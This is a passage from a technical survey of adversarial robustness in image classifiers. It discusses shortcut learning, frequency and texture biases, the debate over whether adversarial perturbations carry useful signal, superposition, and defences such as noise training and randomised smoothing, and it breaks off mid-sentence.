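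Shah and colleagues trained networks on 50 inputs, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. One input required a single threshold to do this, and the other 49 required four each. To find out which inputs the networks used, they randomly shuffled an input's values across the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple input reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex inputs had no effect.

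The networks relied on the simple feature even when the complex ones were more reliable. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy and each complex feature with 100%. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was missing.

Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified case, a network with one hidden layer barely changes its initial weights on the complex feature. A useful feature can therefore end up with almost untrained weights, much like an empty direction, but for a different reason. The complex feature could reduce the loss, but the simple one probably does so first and leaves little loss to drive further changes.

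Networks showed the same preference for simple features on images that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Four convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Adversarial perturbations that each worked on many images changed almost only the digit. On the synthetic data, networks with different architectures had essentially the same perturbation. A shared preference for simple features could therefore explain some of the transfer between networks that random initial weights leave unexplained.

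Relying on the simple feature made the network less robust here because a network that combined all the features would have had a much larger margin. In the two-feature example, the shortcut increased the margin because it had the larger amplitude. A shortcut's effect on robustness therefore depends on which other features the model could have used.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such studies use partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them. Natural photographs rarely contain a feature as simple and reliable as the digit.

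In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the true feature predicted the label with 90% accuracy and the shortcut with 85%, but the shortcut's amplitude was 64 times as large. ReLU networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias increased with depth. Linear models showed much less of it, which agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's result for regression without a penalty.

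An object's size in an image had a similar effect to amplitude. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In more natural pictures of birds, removing parts of the background or its colour helped the network recognise birds on misleading backgrounds.

### Why larger models can rely more on shortcuts

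In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models avoid shortcuts. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men, and the other was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where most birds of both kinds appeared against matching backgrounds. During training, they gave rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in the loss. They measured the worst-group error, which is the model's highest error rate on any combination.

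For hair colour, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, compared with more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. For birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for the models that fitted every image. The average error fell as the models grew, so the larger ones would have looked better on an ordinary test. Without the extra weight on rare combinations, models of every size had a high worst-group error.

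Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of images a model has to memorise. Suppose that, out of 3,000 training images, a shortcut is wrong for 300 and the true feature, which is noisy, is misleading for 480 (16%). A model has to memorise the exceptions to whichever feature it uses. A large model can memorise an image by putting weight on its random details, as in Bombari and Mondelli's experiments with noise frames. Each memorised image adds a similar amount to the squared norm of the weights, so the minimum-norm solution uses the shortcut and memorises its 300 exceptions.

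A small model cannot memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, so giving them more weight in the loss pushes the model towards the true feature. In a large linear classifier that fits every image, the extra weight does not change the solution that training approaches.

Removing images from the common groups does change it. If only 300 of the 2,700 images remain, the shortcut still has 300 exceptions, but the true feature now misleads in only 96 of the 600 images. When Sagawa and colleagues did this on the hair colour task, they kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%, and its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the best small network trained on all the data.

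In their simulations, large models had lower worst-group errors than small ones either when the groups were equally large or when the shortcut was much noisier than the true feature.

### Frequencies that identify a single class

A small set of frequencies can be enough for a network to recognise a particular class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and filtered all test images to contain only those. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18.

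| Class | Recognised in full images | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Filtered images of other classes assigned to this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues infer a frequency shortcut when both of the last two figures are high, as for zebras and container ships. Training on images with altered textures reduced the network's recognition of filtered zebras to 6% but raised its recognition of filtered Siamese cats to 98%. The network also labelled 55% of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. The remaining frequencies may indicate a Siamese cat, or the network may give this answer to many strange images.

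They also tested the network on cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of horses. Zebra was the most similar of its ten classes, but it labelled only 3% of the horses as zebras. They conclude that it had learned zebras' stripes and not their shape. This is weak evidence, because it is hardly a mistake not to label a horse as a zebra.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested frequencies in combination. They divided the spectrum into large patches, kept random selections of 60% of them and measured the loss for each class. They then searched the best selections again with smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained for each class.

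With only these frequencies, a ResNet-18 correctly classified more than half of the test images in 22 of the 1,000 classes. The number was 33 for a ResNet-50, 54 for a vision transformer and 142 for CCT, a compact transformer that includes convolutions. Only one to three classes in each network exceeded 90%. One was "window screen", where the ResNet-18's accuracy was 66% on full images and 94% on filtered ones. Keeping only a few frequencies can turn a picture into regular stripes, so some filtered images may just look more like window screens. The 2025 study's criteria did not include how often images from other classes were assigned to a class, so its results cannot rule this out.

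These classes had higher accuracy than the others on new photographs and on images with noise, blur or simulated weather, but lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. On sketches there was little difference. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that most of the selected frequencies correspond to textures, which renditions often lack. By the usual definition, such a set of frequencies is therefore a shortcut if the classifier has to work on cartoons, but not if it is only used on photographs.

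Classes with frequency shortcuts also had higher accuracy under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 4/255 in a single step. CCT had the most classes with shortcuts and was the most robust of the four networks. A small perturbation cannot easily erase a pattern with a large amplitude, as in the two-feature example. But the comparison does not show that the shortcuts caused the robustness, because these classes were also easier to recognise without an attack and CCT differs from the other networks in its design.

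Low frequencies can be misleading in images where fine texture matters. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images including tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They removed some of the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with simulated fog. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%.

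Şirin and colleagues attribute this to shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but predict the class less well than fine details. These features lower accuracy even on ordinary test images, so they are more like the unreliable simple feature in Shah and colleagues' work than a typical shortcut.

### Do ImageNet networks prefer texture?

For several years, many researchers believed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. This belief came largely from a 2019 experiment that used images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to go by shape. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that networks largely ignore the overall shape of objects.

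*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports several problems with that experiment. The "texture" often included parts of the object's outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They weakened one feature at a time instead of combining conflicting features. They disrupted the overall or local shape by cutting images into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 squares and shuffling the squares. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 people and three networks retained on 16 categories.

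| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. The columns are not fully comparable, because the changes to the images were not equally strong. By the team's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, since both saw the same images.

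The features that networks relied on also varied with the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and many trained on medical images depended more on colour. A bias towards texture is therefore not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

### How to tell the two failures apart

A practitioner who suspects that a network responds to the wrong feature can first check whether the feature varies in the training images and predicts the label, for example by training a small classifier on that feature alone. They can then test whether the network uses the feature. The swapping test of Shah and colleagues works well for this if the feature can be isolated. Swapping cannot reveal leftover weights on a zero-variance direction, because all the swapped values are the same, so detecting those weights requires adding a perturbation along that direction.

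| Check | Shortcut | Zero-variance direction with leftover weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the training label from the feature alone | Better than chance | No better than chance |
| Swap the feature's values between test images | Accuracy falls | Nothing changes |
| Change the feature's value | The output moves towards the label that went with the new value in training | The output moves in a way unrelated to the labels |
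| Retrain from other initial weights | The response is usually similar | The response changes |
| Compare groups in which the feature does and does not match the label | Error is higher where it does not match | No such groups exist |

Comparing groups matters most when the shortcut is hard to see. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Measuring the error separately for patients with and without pneumonia at each hospital would help expose this, even if no one had noticed the token.

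Unlike a shortcut, a memorised nuisance feature can have its values swapped between ordinary test images with little effect on accuracy. The network's response to the feature can remain similar after retraining from other initial weights, but should change after retraining on different images.

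## Do adversarial perturbations carry signal?

Many adversarial perturbations carry signal. Ilyas and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to training images, replaced each label with the perturbation's target class, and trained a new network on the result. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many ordinary test images correctly. It could not have learned to do this from the perturbations if fragility came only from directions without signal. But other perturbations fool a network even though a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the target class, so an attack can succeed without signal.

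### What can a model learn from a perturbation?

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if its average product with the label $y = \pm1$ is positive, and they call a useful feature non-robust if small perturbations can make that average negative. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. In their theoretical model, each input has mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the inputs vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives each one a weight proportional to $\mu/\sigma^2$, so an input with a small $\mu$ still gets a large weight if its variance is much smaller.

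Suppose a linear classifier uses a robust feature with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and a non-robust one with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.1, where $y$ is the class label. Their weights are 1 and 10. A third input is zero in every image, but training has left a weight of 10 on it. A typical image of class 1 has a score of $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. The shortest perturbation that lowers the score to −2 is proportional to the weights and has a length of about 0.28.

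Suppose we give every image a new label, add a perturbation of this length towards that label, and train a second linear model with weights starting at zero. The first training step gives each input a weight proportional to the average product of that input and the new label.

| Input | Typical value in class 1 | After a perturbation towards class −1 | Average product, random new labels | Average product, every label reversed |
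|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Non-robust feature | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Empty input | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second model's weight on the non-robust feature helps it classify ordinary images, but its weight on the empty input does not, because that input is zero in those images. Reversing every label is a stricter test than assigning new labels at random, because reversal makes the robust feature misleading, while random labels make it hardly matter.

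### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions with deep networks. They trained a ResNet-50 normally, then chose a target class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made the network predict that class. They chose the target at random in one version and used the next class in the list in the other, where every cat got the label "deer". They limited the perturbations to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, with the target classes as labels, and tested them on the original test sets.

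| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more surprising result, because a network that had learned from the visible pictures would classify cats as "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network predicted the shifted label for only 16.2% of the test images.

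As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's prediction. A new network trained on these images with next-class labels classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the class after the correct one. Small perturbations therefore do not always outweigh the visible picture in training.

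The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with next-class labels. The new networks' accuracy therefore did not come only from peculiarities of the original test set.

Non-robust features could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to use the same faint features, even if they start from different random weights. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally.

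### Training sets with only robust or non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last hidden layer for a training image. They then changed a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same values, gave it the first image's label, and added it to a new training set. Because the second image was chosen at random, any feature that the robust network did not use should be unrelated to the label.

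They built a non-robust set in the same way from an ordinary network. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results of ordinary training on each set.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, perturbations of length 0.25 | Accuracy, perturbations of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
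| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training data made an ordinary network much more robust, although not nearly as robust as adversarial training did. The architecture and the training method therefore cannot be the whole cause of the fragility.

The gain is smaller under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to test networks trained on robust sets. Accuracy was about 19% for perturbations of length 0.5, and 12% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Accuracy also depended on ordinary training choices. At length 0.5, adding random flips, crops and colour changes to the training images raised it from 8% to 21%.

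### Could the new networks have learned from something else?

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment.

The perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, like the 0.02 in the first table. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the images with random targets. Some of the 63.3% in the original experiment may therefore come from robust features, and a more flexible model might find more of them. With next-class labels, the same method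 gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so this leakage cannot explain the stricter result. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and that networks learn from these.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature, by combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. In the three-input example, one such combination is the robust feature plus ten times the empty input. The empty input is zero on every ordinary image, so the sum equals the robust feature there and is useful. The sum is also non-robust, because a perturbation of just over 0.1, almost entirely along the empty input, makes the sum's average product with the label negative. The definition therefore counts a classifier as a useful,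 non-robust feature even if it is fragile only because of leftover weights.

The relabelling experiment can distinguish the two cases. An attack on Goh's mixed feature changes almost only the useless part, so a model trained with next-class labels would associate the robust part with the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but point out that their networks would have failed the stricter test if they had learned only from mixtures.

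Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, so it still made many mistakes. He then trained a new network on just the 18,768 training images that the first had misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions, and the new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. He also trained a network on pictures of clothing, labelled with the digits that a digit classifier had assigned to them, and it recognised handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

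Wallace concludes that wrong labels from a trained network contain information about how that network makes decisions, so training on them is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. In a small example, he gave 32 points in the plane random labels, trained a network to fit them and computed an adversarial example for each point. A second network, trained only on these examples and their wrong labels, gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Because those labels were random, the decision boundary it had copied would not have helped with new points.

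The distinction matters less for photographs, because Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new images, so whatever the networks had copied must have been useful beyond the training set. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their networks learned the original network's features, but argue that this would not have worked unless those features generalised.

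### Perturbations that do not teach the target class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that work on one network but do not contain features of the target class. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from other random starting weights. At each step of the attack, he moved the image in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f, x, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\Big),$$

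where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the attacked network, $f_i$ one of the other ten, $t$ the target class and $y$ the correct class. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks at the right one. He then repeated the experiment with next-class labels on CIFAR-10, using both his perturbations and standard ones.

| Perturbations and size limit | Fool the attacked network | Produce the target class in another new network | New network trained on them: correct answers | New network trained on them: shifted answers |
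|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels from the visible pictures. All eleven original networks learned from the same dataset, so the vulnerability probably came from something that varies between training runs, such as the initial weights. The theory of leftover weights predicts this, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

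It also doesn't prove that these perturbations contain no signal. The second term in the formula rewards changes that help the other ten networks predict the correct class, so the perturbations may contain signal for the original class. They are also large, with an $\ell_2$ limit five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, and a tighter limit might leave less room for changes that affect only one network.

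With the standard perturbations in the table, under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the new network gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one. This also qualifies the original result, since whether a network relies more on the perturbations or on the visible pictures depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also created a dataset with no faint useful features. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are around −1 or 1, so a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, it failed on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01. The network became fragile only when the data had both pixel noise and wrong labels, which suggests that it used the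 noise to memorise the mislabelled images.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can come from such defects, which they call bugs. But they claim that fixing the bugs would still leave a network vulnerable through features that are useful for classifying ordinary images. They also think Nakkiran's experiment supports their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer were the ones a new network could not learn from.

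### Non-robust features under other learning methods

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods. A contrastive network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, a masked image model fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise. They trained each on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, built by matching hidden-layer values as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then used a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's representations.

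They divided the resulting test accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images. Across the three methods and ordinary supervised learning, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On TinyImageNet, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.65 with supervised learning, but 0.14 or less with contrastive learning and the diffusion model.

Perturbations also transferred poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture, but they transferred well between different architectures trained with labels. In one test, an attack on a contrastive learning loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one learning method, rather than "real" features.

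These features can still carry signal. Whether a feature predicts the label is a property of the images, and supervised networks used these features to classify new images. Even with contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.43. If the baseline was the 78.5% from the other test, the accuracy was about 34%, well above chance.

The low ratios may also have a simpler cause. Each image in the non-robust set looks like the random picture it started from, which is unrelated to the image's label. A supervised network has to use the faint features to predict the labels, but training without labels does not favor those features over the visible picture. The experiment therefore shows that networks trained by different methods use different features, which limits how much non-robust features can explain transfer.

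### Superposition

A perturbation can also consist of real features that have nothing to do with the target class. This can happen when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The network represents feature $j$ by a direction $v_j$ in one of its layers, and an input that contains features in amounts $a_i$ produces the vector $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. With directions of length 1, reading out feature $j$ gives

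$$\langle v_j, h\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,\langle v_j, v_i\rangle.$$

The second term is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have only $m$ perpendicular directions. Interference does little harm if few features are present at once. But an adversary can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

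Suppose a linear network receives the evidence for each of six classes and stores it in two dimensions, with the six directions 60 degrees apart. It predicts the class with the highest readout. An input has evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others. The readouts for classes 1 and 2 are then 1 and 0.5. The shortest perturbation that makes them equal has a length of 0.29:

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Readout after |
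|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |

A slightly longer perturbation makes the network predict class 2, although the evidence still clearly favours class 1. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 6, which are neither the original class nor the target. With six perpendicular directions, the perturbation would need a length of 0.71 and would make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 equal.

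Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on a task of this kind, with 6, 30 or 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. For a linear network that multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and has class directions $w_j$, the best perturbation for changing class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W^\top(w_k - w_j)$. Projected gradient descent found perturbations whose cosine similarity with this prediction was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

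This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. It would hold for any linear network of this form, including one whose features do not interfere. The transfer results are more informative. When networks arranged their features differently, only 5% of successful attacks on one network worked on another, but this rose to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. Correlations between the inputs influence the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data can develop the same weaknesses from different initial weights.

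Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer before the final one, with 0.2 to 1 dimensions per class, and report that attacks followed the pattern of interference between the classes. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last hidden layer, fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but far more than the ten of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network therefore does not need superposition to separate the classes. However, weight decay can reduce the number of dimensions it uses, and other features may still interfere in earlier layers.

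Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied the probability that a feature was present from 1 to 0.1, and the networks stored more features in superposition when this probability was lower. They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except when they stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

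Adversarial training then reduced superposition in the networks. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so superposition is not the only factor that affects robustness.

No one knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure or control superposition in one. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of different sizes, and trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks better, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition.

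Adversarial training may also have made the networks stop using many non-robust features, which would leave fewer features to store and make reconstruction easier. In that case, less superposition would be a side effect of the change that made the networks robust. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the superposition in a real network while keeping its features the same, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this.

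### How one perturbation can contain both

The argument against explaining fragility by signal-free directions alone has four steps:

1. If a network responded to small perturbations only along signal-free directions, its adversarial perturbations would contain nothing that helps to classify ordinary images.
2. A new network trained on these perturbations with next-class labels could then learn only from the visible pictures, and would get almost every ordinary image wrong.
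3. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, such a network got 43.7% of them right.
4. The perturbations therefore contained signal, and the network that produced them was sensitive to it.

A similar argument shows that not every successful perturbation works by adding useful features of the target class. If they all did, a new network could learn the target classes from any set of them, but it could not learn them from Nakkiran's perturbations. Neither argument shows how much of an ordinary perturbation is signal.

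Theory suggests that a small share can be enough. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved that networks with one hidden layer can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples when the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. Even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed the condition on the inputs but required very wide networks. It proved that the resulting predictions agree with those of a network trained on correctly labelled images. The proof assumes two classes and a fixed output layer, so it does not cover the deep networks in the experiments.

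A linear model shows why this kind of learning works. Let $w$ be the weights of the attacked model. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards the label $t_i = \pm1$ is $\epsilon\,t_i\,w/\|w\|$. If a new model starts at zero and trains on $N$ perturbed images $x_i$ with these labels, its first step is proportional to

$$\sum_i t_i\Big(x_i + \epsilon\,t_i\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \sum_i t_i x_i + N\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

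If the labels are random, the images in the first sum mostly cancel, and its length grows only as $\sqrt N$. The perturbations all add up along $w$, so the second term grows as $N$. For 10,000 images of length 10 and perturbations of length 0.5, the two terms have lengths of about 1,000 and 5,000, and the new weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the old ones. If every label is reversed instead, the images no longer cancel, which makes learning from the perturbations harder.

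The new model copies all of $w$, including any leftover weights. The earlier linear model has one useful weight of 1 and 1,000 leftover weights of about 0.1. The squared length of its weights is 11, and the leftover weights account for 10 of that, so 91% of the squared length of each perturbation lies along directions without signal. A new model can still learn from the other 9%. If the useful input has values around 1, the perturbations add about 1,500 to the new weight on it, while the random sum adds or subtracts only about 100. The copied leftover weights do not affect the new model's accuracy, because ordinary images are zero along those directions.

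Accuracy after relabelling can therefore be high even if the perturbations consist mostly of changes without signal. Transfer to another network better indicates how strong the shared part is. With a length limit of 2.5, Nakkiran's standard perturbations produced the target class in another network 82.5% of the time, so the part that affects both networks was usually enough by itself to produce that class. It may be enough less often at shorter lengths.

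The share of signal in a perturbation probably also depends on how the network was trained. Ilyas and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for the networks they trained on modified images. If the network that supplied the perturbations had the same setting, weight decay would have removed much of any weight left over from initialisation before the attack. Repeating the relabelling experiment with fully connected networks and no weight decay would test the signal-free explanation under more favourable conditions.

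## What reduces the sensitivity, and how much remains?

Several training methods make image classifiers much less sensitive to small perturbations, but none makes them as accurate under attack as on unaltered images. The best networks on the main public leaderboard still lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy when an adversary perturbs the images. Smaller initial weights and weight decay keep the weights small. Gradient penalties, adversarial training and training with noise make the loss depend on weights that ordinary training does not constrain. Filters remove chosen directions from an image before it reaches the network.

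### Training with noise

Suppose a linear model trains on images with random noise $n$ added, which has mean zero and variance $s^2$ in every pixel. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[(\langle w, x+n\rangle - y)^2\right] = (\langle w, x\rangle - y)^2 + s^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero, and the last term is the variance of $\langle w, n\rangle$. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to ridge regression. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits this result to Bishop (1995).

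In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(10, -9)$ both give perfect predictions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the squared error of the first model and 1.81 to that of the second. The robust model now has the lower loss, even though the training procedure uses no information about which direction carries no signal.

Noise also shrinks the useful weights, as any ridge penalty does. In the three-frequency experiment of Ma and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce the useful weights from 5 and 10 to 2.5 and 2. Adding noise only along directions known to carry no signal avoids this, because it penalises only the weights there.

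The noise has to be new each time the model trains on an image. If an image keeps the same noise, the model can memorise that noise as a nuisance feature, like the frames in Bombari and Mondelli.

Randomised smoothing also uses noise when classifying new images. It makes many noisy copies of an image and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel and the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer, whether or not its direction carries signal. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed length is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

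Covering every direction takes a lot of noise, which can lower accuracy. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead add noise mainly along directions in which an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training set differ. They tested both methods on recognising smiles in photographs of faces. With equal noise in all directions, the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer was 72% at a noise setting of 0.1 and 45% at 0.5. With their method, it was 92% at both settings.

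The same setting adds much less noise in their method, because they multiply it by the local variance. Their guarantee also does not cover perturbations along directions in which the neighbours don't differ, where leftover weights would matter most. It is meant for natural changes to an image rather than attacks.

### Penalising the input gradient

A small perturbation $n$ changes a network's output $f(x)$ by about $\langle \nabla f(x), n\rangle$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient with respect to the image. Noise with variance $s^2$ therefore adds about $s^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$ to the expected squared error, as long as the network is nearly linear over the range of the noise. One can instead add a penalty on the gradient directly to the loss.

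Srinivas and colleagues split this penalty into two parts. If the images lie on a manifold, the gradient has a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, so

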